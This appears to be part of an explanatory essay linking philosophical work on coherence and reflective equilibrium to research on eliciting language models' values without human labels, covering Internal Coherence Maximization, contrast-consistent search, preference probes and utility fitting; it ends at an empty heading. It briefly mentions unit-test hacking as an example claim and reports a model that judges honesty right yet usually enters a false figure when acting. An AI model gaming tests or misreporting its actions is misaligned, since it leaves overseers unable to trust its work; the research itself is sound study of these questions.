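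Both views are coherent. If she chooses the second, she does so because she is more confident in her judgment about the surgeon than in the principle. Her confidence plays the same role as a label in training a probe, although she can later decide that the label was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes judgments as expressing a person's moral outlook and principles as candidate representations of it. Reflective equilibrium is therefore a way of extending and correcting labels.

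Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that someone could follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and still hold absurd views. They imagine a person whose considered judgments include a duty to kill people at random now and then. If he is calm, confident and disinterested, Rawls's conditions don't exclude this judgment, and he may find principles that fit it. If we tighten the conditions so that only reasonable judgments count, the outcome depends mostly on which judgments we admit before the method begins, and we still need to know what makes a judgment reasonable.

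Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, reply that we should drop the entry conditions. They think the method is stronger if it assesses doubtful commitments along with everything else instead of excluding them at the start. This would probably rule out many ordinary prejudices, which tend to conflict with other things people believe, but it wouldn't rule out the views of a killer with few other moral commitments. Baumberger and Brun, who also defend the method, require enough of the final commitments to have some credibility independent of coherence. The killer's position can fail this requirement, but so can any position whose starting points nobody has reason to trust.

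### The same problem for belief

Philosophers have made nearly the same objection to coherence as a test of belief. Coherentists hold that how well beliefs fit together is what justifies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists two traditional worries. The first is that coherence concerns only relations among beliefs, so it is unclear why it should indicate anything about the world. The second is that any coherent system of beliefs is contradicted by other systems that are just as coherent. For example, ten statements allow 1,024 logically possible worlds, each incompatible with the others.

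Most coherentists respond by giving some beliefs a special role. For Laurence BonJour these are beliefs that arise spontaneously, like those from perception, and for C. I. Lewis they are what people actually report or seem to remember. So coherentists start only with what somebody actually believes or reports, rather than with every consistent story, and ask what we learn when several of these beliefs or reports agree.

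### Two witnesses

Suppose that one of ten people committed a burglary and that each is equally likely to have done it. John is one of them. A witness names John with a probability of 0.6 if he did it and 0.2 if he didn't. After one such report, the probability that he did it is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.06}{0.24} = 25\%$$

If another witness, with the same reliability, independently names him too, we use each of the witness's probabilities twice:

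$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6^2}{0.1 \times 0.6^2 + 0.9 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.036}{0.072} = 50\%$$

Neither report is convincing alone, but together they make John's guilt five times as likely as it was at the start. The result depends on what the witnesses are like:

| Witnesses | After one report | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Partly reliable and independent | 25% | 50% |
| Partly reliable, but the second copies the first | 25% | 25% |
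| Independent, and equally likely to name John whether or not he did it | 10% | 10% |
| Independent, but misled (0.2 if he did it, 0.6 if he didn't) | 3.6% | 1.2% |

Every row has the same two statements, which agree perfectly, but in the last row their agreement makes them less likely to be true. Agreement among reports therefore has something like a sign ambiguity, because we can't tell whether it is evidence for or against them until we know whether the witnesses tend to be right.

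Lewis thought that agreement between reports helps only if each report has some credibility of its own. BonJour replied that independence is enough, because there are so many possible false stories that independent liars would hardly ever tell the same one. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right, given the usual definitions. If two independent reports each leave the probability of a claim unchanged, together they also leave it unchanged, as in the third row.

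Michael Huemer disputes the definitions and proposes calling a report worthless alone if it leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness doesn't back it up. Under that definition, agreement between two such reports can raise the probability. But suppose we change the witnesses' probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. An unsupported report then leaves John's probability at 10%, so it meets Huemer's definition, yet a single report raises it to about 14% before we hear from the other witness. The witnesses are still partly reliable, so the example doesn't show that agreement alone can create evidence.

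### Why more coherence doesn't always mean more truth

Once the sources are independent and partly reliable, one would expect more coherent reports to be more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, proved that no ranking of sets of claims by their coherence can guarantee this. Suppose three sources each report a different claim. Let *a₀* be the probability, before we hear the reports, that all three claims are true, *a₁* the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Let *x* be how likely a source is to report a false claim, divided by how likely it is to report a true one. After the reports, the probability that all three are true is

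$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 + a_3 x^3}$$

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of claims, here called X and Y:

| | Set X | Set Y |
|---|---|---|
| All three true (*a₀*) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one false (*a₁*) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two false (*a₂*) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three false (*a₃*) | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| All true, after reports with *x* = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| All true, after reports with *x* = 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

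X is more likely than Y to be true when the sources are less reliable, but less likely when they are more reliable. More reliable sources rarely make two mistakes at once, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is more probable in X. Less reliable sources often make two, which makes Y less likely to be true. The rule that coherence makes truth more likely therefore fails for the more reliable sources if we call X more coherent, and for the less reliable ones if we call Y more coherent.

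Olsson's own theorem concerns two witnesses who report the same thing. No measure of coherence can both vary with the probabilities in this situation and always go up when truth becomes more likely. A measure by Tomoji Shogenji shows how this can happen. For two agreeing reports it equals one divided by the initial probability of what they say. In the burglary it gives 10. If there had been only two suspects, it would give 2, because agreement would have been less striking. But the same two witnesses would then have made John's guilt 90% likely instead of 50%. (Olsson lets the initial probability vary, as here, while Bovens and Hartmann keep it fixed.)

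These results are narrower than they may sound. Bovens and Hartmann suspect that the weakest assumption is that we can always rank two sets by coherence. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, they still hold that coherence raises our confidence in independent, partly reliable sources, other things being equal. Wouter Meijs and Igor Douven suggest several ways around the results in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (2007). One is to hold more things fixed in the comparison, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holding enough fixed would make coherence track truth by definition. The encyclopedia also reports simulations by Staffan Angere in which the more coherent set was usually the more probable one on almost every established measure. So coherence is often a useful guide to truth, but only if the sources are already somewhat reliable.

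### Whether moral judgments are good witnesses

Moral judgments often agree, within a person and between people. Before we treat this agreement as evidence of moral truth, we need to know whether the judgments are independent and at least partly reliable.

People's moral judgments are only partly independent. Children learn much of their morality from parents, teachers and religion, so a million people with the same upbringing may provide little more evidence than one. Agreement between societies with little contact is better evidence, and so is agreement that goes against people's interests. Agreement about morality is also less surprising because moral questions tend to have few possible answers. Two people guessing at random would pick the same suspect out of ten 10% of the time, but would agree on whether an act is wrong half the time.

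Reliability is the harder condition to meet. Moral realists think there are moral truths and that we can recognise at least some of them. Many say we do this by reflection, much as we come to see that a proof is valid, and they point to judgments that hardly anyone doubts, such as that agony is bad.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value*, challenges this picture. Her target, as Davies (2015) summarises it, is the view that some evaluative facts hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Most realists accept that evolution strongly influenced those attitudes. Street asks how this influence is related to the independent facts, and she thinks that both possible answers are bad for the realist:

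- If there is no relation, evolution pushed our judgments in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they had ended up mostly correct. This is the third row of the witness table.
- If there is a relation, the realist has to explain it. The obvious explanation is that our ancestors survived better because they could detect moral truths. But there is a simpler one. Parents who felt that they should care for their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct.

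Perception does better in the same comparison. We have to mention leopards to explain why seeing them helped our ancestors survive, whereas we can explain why caring for children helped them without mentioning that such care is good. Ordinary beliefs about the world therefore include some reports whose reliability we can explain, so the search for coherence among those beliefs can start from these reports.

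Enoch offers realists a way to explain how moral judgments could often be true even though no ancestor ever detected a moral fact. Suppose that survival is generally good. Evolution favoured judgments that promote survival, so it would have favoured judgments that are often true. The objection is that "survival is good" is itself the kind of moral judgment in doubt. Enoch's defenders can answer that we also have to rely on perception when we check whether perception is reliable. This is a fair point about perception, but Caligula could use the same strategy. He could assume that suffering is good, and then explain why creatures who enjoy cruelty judge so well.

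Realists can also say that reflection has corrected what evolution gave us. For instance, many people now reject favouritism towards their own group, even though such favouritism probably helped their ancestors. Street replies that when we reflect, we assess some evaluative judgments in light of others, which evolution also influenced. Realists therefore need at least one kind of moral judgment whose reliability doesn't depend on the rest. Some think the experience of pain provides it, since someone in agony seems to be directly aware of something bad. Street argues at length that pain doesn't rescue realism.

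Her own view avoids the coincidence by rejecting independent evaluative facts. What is valuable for a person depends on what follows from the values they already have, together with the nonmoral facts. Coherence can then show someone that they have misunderstood what their own values require. But because this reasoning starts from a person's existing values, Caligula would reach different conclusions from his.

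## Unsupervised elicitation applied to preferences and moral judgments

Coherent judgments are good evidence only if they are somewhat reliable to begin with. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels data without human labels, takes its starting judgments from a language model that has learned to predict human writing, then looks for labels that support one another according to that model. In the published tests, ICM labels preferences and everyday moral judgments about as well as people do, whereas contrast-consistent search does little better than chance on preferences. Much of ICM's success seems to come from the value word in the prompt, such as "harmless", and from what the model has learned about how people use that word.

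### How the method chooses labels

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). It uses only the probabilities that a pretrained model with no assistant training gives to the words "True" and "False" after a claim, not the model's activations, which a probe would read.

To score a set of labels, we hide one label, show the model all the other claims with their labels, and note the probability it gives to the hidden label. We do this for each label in turn and add up the logarithms. The result is the set's mutual predictability, which is high when the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can work out from examples. The full score also includes a penalty:

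$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled claims}) - I$$

Here *yᵢ* is the label of claim *xᵢ*, *I* counts contradictions between labels, and α is a weight, usually 50. For preferences, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must have opposite labels, which is negation consistency applied to comparisons.

There are far too many sets of labels to try them all, so the method searches step by step:

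1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick any claim and give it the label that the model finds more probable, given the other labels.
3. If this contradicts another label, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on.

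### Lying and hacking unit tests

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. (Hacking unit tests means getting a program past its automatic checks without making it work.)

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

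The consistency rule excludes 12 of the 16 possible sets of labels. The table shows three of the four allowed sets and one excluded set, with invented probabilities and α set to 50. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice.

| Labels | Probability of each label, given the others | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
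| True, False, True, False | 0.7 | −1.43 | 0 | −71 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.5 | −2.77 | 0 | −139 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.99 | −0.04 | 4 | −6 |

The second row reverses every label in the first, and the two are equally consistent. Only the model's understanding of "harmless" favours the first. If we wrote "harmful" in all four claims, its understanding of that word should favour the second. The labels in the third row count lying as bad but hacking the tests as acceptable, which fits no familiar concept, so they are hard to predict.

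The last row has the best score even though its labels contradict each other, because a model given three "True" labels will predict a fourth with high probability. The search therefore needs a separate step to repair contradictions. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many of them.

The first row scores higher than the second only if the model doesn't fully adopt the reversed rule from its examples. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related score, the probability of all the labels together, which doesn't have this weakness. Suppose that before seeing any labels, a model is 90% sure that they will follow the usual meaning of "harmless" and gives a 10% chance to the reverse, and that it can work out which from one label. Every label is then certain given the others, so both rows have a mutual predictability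 of 0. But the probability of all four labels together is 0.9 for the first row and 0.1 for the second, because the model has to predict the first label from the word "harmless" alone.

In Internal Coherence Maximization, the word may therefore matter most early in the search, when the model has only a few random labels to go by. Its influence seems strong. When Wen and colleagues started a TruthfulQA test with all the initial labels wrong, the search lost only a moderate amount of accuracy and didn't settle on the reversed answers.

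Qiu and colleagues conclude that the supervision in such methods is already present in the pretrained model. Their main theorem concerns methods that favour answers that are likely under a prior, an initial assignment of probabilities. The prior closest to the process that generates the correct answers gives the best guarantee of worst-case accuracy. If "correct" means what people would say, a model trained on human writing is a good choice of prior. The theorem gives no reason to expect correct moral answers where people are mostly wrong.

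### Results on preferences

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the method's labels and compared them with models trained on labels from people or from the benchmark.

| Task | Contrast-consistent search (%) | Internal Coherence Maximization (%) | Training with supplied labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
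| Alpaca (preferences) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

In Alpaca, the model picks the more helpful and harmless of two answers to a user's request. The correct answer is the one that most of four people preferred, while each human training label came from one person. The method's 2.5-point advantage over human labels is therefore an advantage in predicting a majority, which doesn't establish that the model judges better than people do.

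The 53% for contrast-consistent search on Alpaca is about what chance would give. Random guesses on the 933 test pairs would typically score as high if we chose the best of ten unrelated layers and the better sign. Both methods present the model with a claim about which answer is better. But Internal Coherence Maximization uses the model's own predictions of "True" and "False", so it relies on the meanings the model has learned for those words, whereas contrast-consistent search has to find a suitable direction among many others.

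The consistency rule matters much more for preferences than for truth. Without it, accuracy fell moderately on TruthfulQA but badly on Alpaca, where the search nearly always gave every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues don't explain why Alpaca is more vulnerable. It is probably because the model is less sure which answer is better than whether a simple claim is true, so identical labels are easier to predict from one another than labels that track which answer is better. Requiring opposite labels for "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" prevents the search from labeling every claim the same way, but doesn't determine which answer is better.

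Follow-up work suggests that coherence adds little on Alpaca. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 70B with a single randomly labelled example, and its accuracy came within one point of what it reached with correctly labelled examples. A random label can't teach the model which answers are better, so the example presumably only makes the task clear. On GSM8K, by contrast, accuracy was at most about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones.

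Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce the method's success on Alpaca, using the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 claims. Someone without correct labels wouldn't know to stop at the peak. The TruthfulQA result may be inflated too, because the consistency rule there grouped answers by whether their correct labels matched, which leaks information about those labels.

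### Poems about the sun and an assistant without human labels

Wen and colleagues also designed a test that the method should fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, then generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The prompt asked which poem was better, and the correct answer was always the one containing "sun". The method did no better than guessing.

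The right labels would also be coherent here, because a model could easily learn the sun rule from enough examples, and the labels would then predict one another very well. But the search starts from a few random labels and the word "better", which probably leads it towards ordinary poetic merit. A person's private taste isn't in the prompt or in the model's general idea of a good poem, so the search can't find it.

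In the most ambitious experiment, which used a concept the model had learned, Wen and colleagues took 5,000 pairs of answers and had the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4 label claims of the form "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They used these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then trained one assistant to produce answers that this reward model scored highly, and another using a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels.

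The two assistants received similar average scores. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from a reward model that Anthropic uses in production for Claude Opus 4, so they measure agreement with Anthropic's existing standards. In a direct test of the reward models, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained without them, so human labels still helped, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.

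### Crowd judgments of right and wrong

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied the method to moral questions. Their first dataset was a sample of 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgments by crowd workers. A typical item is "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". The method reached at least 81% accuracy with each of four pretrained models, about the same as fine-tuning on human labels. Without the method, Llama 3.1 8B scored barely above chance and the 70B version scored about 75%.

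Accuracy here means agreement with the crowd. Norm Bank is presented as a record of what participants thought, with no claim that they were right. A model that represented a better morality than the crowd's would score lower than one that matched the crowd.

The second dataset, ETHICS, covers several moral frameworks. Its labels came from workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and its creators discarded items on which the workers disagreed too much. With Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

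| Framework | Without the method (%) | With the method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 65 | 86 |
| Deontology and justice | about 58 | 80 |
| Utilitarianism | 52 | 60 |

Utilitarianism was also the weakest area for the other models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 60% with Mistral 7B and from 76% to 82% with Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 94% on deontology and justice. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this weakness to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people, but their example doesn't require that. It compares two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, one in which he giggles whenever he is caught and one in which he gets tired enough to nap without whining. The prompt first asks which statement is "more useful" and then presents a claim about which is "more pleasant". The more useful afternoon might not be the more pleasant one, so the low scores may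 partly reflect confusion about which quality to judge.

A third test checks for something like universalizability. Alizadeh and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on Delphi, a model trained to predict people's moral judgments. The test combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups, such as poor people, immigrants and the citizens of various countries. A model makes an error when it denies a right to a group. The pretrained models made errors in 12.0% of cases, their chatbot versions in 9.9%, and the method in 4.1%.

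This is a smaller success than it seems, because mutual predictability rewards giving similar statements the same label, which is usually correct here. Some answers counted as errors may also be correct. Whether people in a dictatorship "have the right" to leave their country could be a question about its laws, and the answer may then be "no". All the models made fewer errors on statements that people *should* have these rights.

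### Labels for Democrats, Republicans and whole countries

If the method finds whatever coherent values the prompt points to, it should find conflicting sets of values when given different prompts. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) tested this in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* by naming a group in the prompt, such as Democrats, Republicans or the people of a particular country. For each group, the method labelled survey questions with the answers that fitted together best. Llama 3.1 70B then used these labelled questions as examples to predict the group's answers to new questions.

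For American political groups, the model was right 81.9% of the time with the method's labels and 81.0% with the groups' actual answers. For countries, the figures were 71.7% and 71.2%. The method therefore finds the values of whichever party the prompt names, Democratic or Republican. Both parties' values are coherent enough for the search to find, so coherence doesn't favour either.

Coherence made the examples more useful. When Mahbub and colleagues changed some labels at random but kept the number of mistakes the same, accuracy on both surveys fell by about eight points. Unlike random mistakes, the method's mistakes tend to fit the group's other views.

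For Nigeria, Russia and political independents, the method did not significantly improve on simply naming the group, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the model's training data contain too little about some populations. Independents may also be hard to predict because they disagree with one another so much that no single coherent set of answers describes them.

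### Probing harmful and safe statements

These experiments all use a model's outputs. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) instead used activations in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They applied contrast-consistent search to pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are not suited for leadership roles" and "Women excel in leadership roles". They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement and tested whether the resulting probe separated the safe statements from the harmful ones.

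In seven models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy reached 75% in 28% of the layers, compared with only 1.6% of the layers in nine smaller models.

The controls are the most useful part of the study. In one dataset, "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so detecting the word alone barely helps a probe tell them apart. Sadiekh and colleagues then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Where the probe had separated the statements reasonably well, its accuracy fell, which suggests it had relied on how "not" changes the meaning. Other replacements, such as "moo" and "432", also lowered accuracy. But a version of DeBERTa fine-tuned on hate speech kept much the same pattern of activations without "not", so other words may have caused the separation in that model.

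To measure whether a probe accepts both statements in a pair or rejects both, Sadiekh and colleagues define a contradiction index:

$$CI = p(\text{safe, Yes})\,p(\text{harmful, Yes}) + p(\text{safe, No})\,p(\text{harmful, No})$$

A low value means the probe treats the statements as opposites. In a made-up example, a model that accepts the safe statement has probabilities of 0.92, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.89, in the order of the formula, and an index of 0.17. A model that accepts the harmful statement has probabilities of 0.14, 0.91, 0.86 and 0.09, and an index of 0.20. The indices differ only because of the chosen numbers, since swapping "safe" and "harmful" doesn't change the formula. The study's other new measure, polar consistency, has the same symmetry. A model that consistently accepts racist statements could therefore score as well as one that consistently rejects them, and we need labels to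 tell the two apart.

Even with the right sign, the direction may not represent harm. Most of the harmful statements are also false, and adding "Yes" prompts the model to judge whether they are true. Separating truth from harm would require harmful true statements and harmless false ones.

### When another feature is more salient

Existing benchmarks favour unsupervised methods because the concept in the prompt is usually prominent and the questions have agreed answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without these advantages. They tested contrast-consistent search, principal component analysis and bootstrapped prompting. Bootstrapped prompting uses a model's answers from one round as examples in the next, and needs less compute than Internal Coherence Maximization, a related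 method. They also trained a probe with labels on an easy task, choosing the larger of two numbers, and applied it to the harder tasks.

Their first challenge extends the experiments with random words and Alice's opinions to more realistic distractions. When the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

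In other tests, the distraction was already part of the text. Given statements by politicians and other public figures, the methods classified political leaning well when the prompt asked for it. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, nearly all of them still tracked political leaning more closely than correctness. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. Even when the prompt names a concept, then, a method can track a more salient one, particularly one that carries a strong judgment of its own.

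### Imbalanced data and questions without agreed answers

The second challenge is that the training data may contain very few examples of one kind. A company looking for misbehaviour in its models, for example, will mostly have records of harmless behaviour. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands that were either safe or malicious, and measured how often a safe sequence scored above a malicious one.

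When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons, which doesn't use those sequences, exceeded 75%. That probe reached 87% with Llama 3.1 70B but only 67% with the 8B model. Even with balanced data, results on this task were often poor, partly because of salient features such as length.

On mathematics problems, contrast-consistent search did much worse when all the training solutions were correct. This is expected, because subtracting the averages should then remove the information about truth. But it did as well as usual, or better, when all the solutions were incorrect. Canavan and colleagues call this second result surprising and don't explain it.

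The third challenge matters most for values. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with liberal and conservative claims about what society should do. Ideally, a method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and political claims in between, because the political claims have no agreed answer.

The measure of success was the share of the variation in scores that came from differences among the mathematics solutions. Suppose these solutions score 2 or −2, equally often. If the political claims also score 2 or −2, the share is 50%. If they score 0.5 or −0.5, the share is 4/(4 + 0.25), or about 94%. Every method without labels for the task had a share below 60%, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well.

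The methods failed in different ways. Contrast-consistent search learned to separate mathematics from politics. According to Canavan and colleagues' summary of the work, bootstrapped prompting classified every politically liberal answer as correct. Those labels are easy to predict from one another, so a score that rewards coherence can't detect the problem. A user could mistake one political outlook for a set of facts, and the method's confidence would not reveal the mistake.

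Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, combining unsupervised training with labels from the easy task and combining many probes in the hope that some would track the right feature. Neither worked reliably. Using many principal components avoided the confusion between facts and political leaning, but not the confusion between sexual explicitness and toxicity. They concede that mixing mathematics with politics is unrealistic and made it easier for some methods to separate the two subjects.

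### What the anchor is, and whether it is enough for alignment

Naming a different group in the prompt produces different labels, so coherence does not choose the values. The value word isn't enough by itself either, because asking about factual correctness didn't work. The anchor in these experiments is a value word, sometimes with the name of a group, together with a concept the model has learned from human text. The anchor works when the model connects the word to that concept more strongly than to any competing feature.

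In these experiments, the model must also know how people use the word "true". People usually mean the same thing by it even when they disagree about a claim, but those who disagree about whether a policy is harmless may be applying different standards. Someone therefore has to choose the value word and the group whose standards apply, and that choice largely determines what the method finds.

Wen and colleagues argue that the method can still help with alignment. In their proposal, people write a constitution for the model, and the method labels which of two answers follows it better. Those labels train a reward model, which then trains the assistant. People still have to check that the model interprets the constitution as they intended.

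The proposal is reasonable for training, because training needs an accurate signal of what people want, and represented values can provide one. The Claude Sonnet 4 experiment suggests that such a signal can shape behaviour. The main weakness is that the method is hardest to check on questions people can't answer reliably, which is where it would be most useful. Canavan and colleagues warn that it could fail on those questions without anyone noticing.

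The proposal also doesn't reveal what already drives a model's behaviour. If we applied the method to OLMo-3 and the hospital story, it would very likely label the honest entry as right, since the model consistently chose that entry when asked about Dana in the third person. The labels would be coherent and most people would agree with them, but they wouldn't show that the same model usually enters 29 when it has to act.

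## Using a model's own choices to identify its values

We can take the labels from a model's choices instead of its judgments. This requires no human opinion about what is good, but it assumes that the model chooses what it values.

### Forced choices and fitted utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. Typical outcomes were "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each question ten times. The list has 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about a selection, favouring pairs for which the model's preference was still uncertain.

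A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. Mazeika and colleagues therefore fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next and the outcome with the higher utility at that moment wins. In the version they used, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of *x* follows a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

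$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu(x)-\mu(y), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}$$

Here *d* is the gap between the two means, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. The table gives invented values for three outcomes.

| Outcome | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
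| Global poverty rates decline by 10%. | 2 | 0.5 |
| You receive $500,000. | 1 | 0.5 |
| Some AIs become citizens of Japan. | 0 | 15.5 |

The model picks less poverty over the money with probability Φ(1/1), or 84%. It picks less poverty over citizenship with probability Φ(2/4), or 69%, even though the gap in means is twice as large, because its answers about citizenship vary so much. Fitting works in reverse, adjusting the means and variances until the formula matches the observed choices.

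Larger models gave more coherent answers. The probability that three outcomes formed a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. Larger models' fitted utilities also predicted new choices better, and the utility they gave a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

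These results make it hard to dismiss the choices as noise, but a model that ranked options by the expected amount of anything, valuable or not, would pass the same tests involving preference cycles and lotteries.

It is also unclear whose preferences these are. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer the same kind of question while simulating various politicians. The utilities for its simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those for its simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at 0.13 with those for its simulated Donald Trump. The same network can therefore produce many utility functions, depending on whom it simulates. Without an instruction to simulate someone, it presumably answers as the assistant its developers trained it to be.

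### Probes with the model as the labeller

Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from a model's activations as it read the outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted without activations. They concluded that the models contain internal representations of utility.

This search uses labels, because the model supplies one each time it answers "A" or "B". A truth probe trained the same way would learn from a model's own answers to factual questions, and it would copy any falsehood that the model consistently states. Reading activations was supposed to avoid this problem. A probe trained on stated preferences can show where a model stores the information behind its answers, but we can't expect it to reveal a value that the answers conceal.

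People's preferences seem harder to read from activations. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained a linear probe to tell which of two replies a person had preferred. The probe was right 61.5% of the time, against 51.8% for always picking the longer reply. An earlier version had reported 84.5% for a linear probe and 95.2% for a more complicated one, but the 95.2% was mostly due to a test that always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran that test, accuracy was 94.9%, and swapping the replies lowered it to 19.2%. The model has only 2.6 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better. Results are more encouraging when the judge is a model. Maiya (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, reports that probes for such judgments carry over to new domains and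 can beat fine-tuned evaluators with the same amount of training data.

### One ranking or several

A random-utility model treats a language model's inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that inconsistent answers often come from several rankings, each internally consistent. They asked seven open models to compare all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks were to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger city and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings.

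Their test uses a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the rule requires it to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Any model with one ranking and the same kind of noise for every item obeys this rule. The language models broke it more often than chance would explain in nearly every task, even when the wording and order stayed the same. On the car dilemmas, the average violation was typically between 2.6 and 9.2 percentage points larger than a single noisy ranking would produce.

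In the table above, the model picks less poverty over money 84% of the time and money over citizenship 60% of the time. The rule then requires it to pick less poverty over citizenship at least 84% of the time, but it does so only 69% of the time. That doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their fit gives each outcome its own variance. A single ranking can therefore break the rule if the model is much less settled about some outcomes than others. But it can't produce a stable cycle, because the formula always favours the outcome with the higher mean. Chawla and colleagues found at least one cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

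They propose that a model first draws one of several rankings at random and then chooses by it, with some noise. Averaging the rankings can produce cycles, as it did with the majority of three people. The effective number of rankings equals the actual number if all are equally common and is lower if some dominate. On the car dilemmas, the estimates included these:

| Who chose | Effective number of rankings |
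|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 |
| People | 2.57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 |

In the human data, a ranking that favors children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of choices, and one that favors doctors and executives accounted for 26%. A single average ranking can hide this difference. For the language models, using several rankings usually predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as using one. The gains were largest on the car dilemmas and half-lives.

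There are reasons not to take the counts literally. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas, yet its violations still exceeded the expected level by about 3.3 points, so holding several rankings can't fully explain violations. Some models also needed several rankings for plain facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues sensibly call this confusion. Some of the apparent disagreement about whom to sacrifice could be confusion too. They concede that they have no independent check on the rankings.

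If the mixture account is right, a single value direction can be badly misleading. Suppose that half the time a model follows a ranking that saves the child, and the other half it follows one that saves the executive. A probe trained on the average would give both the same score, as though the model had no preference between them. We would need to find a direction for each ranking and learn what makes the model switch.

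### Whether stated preferences carry over to other settings

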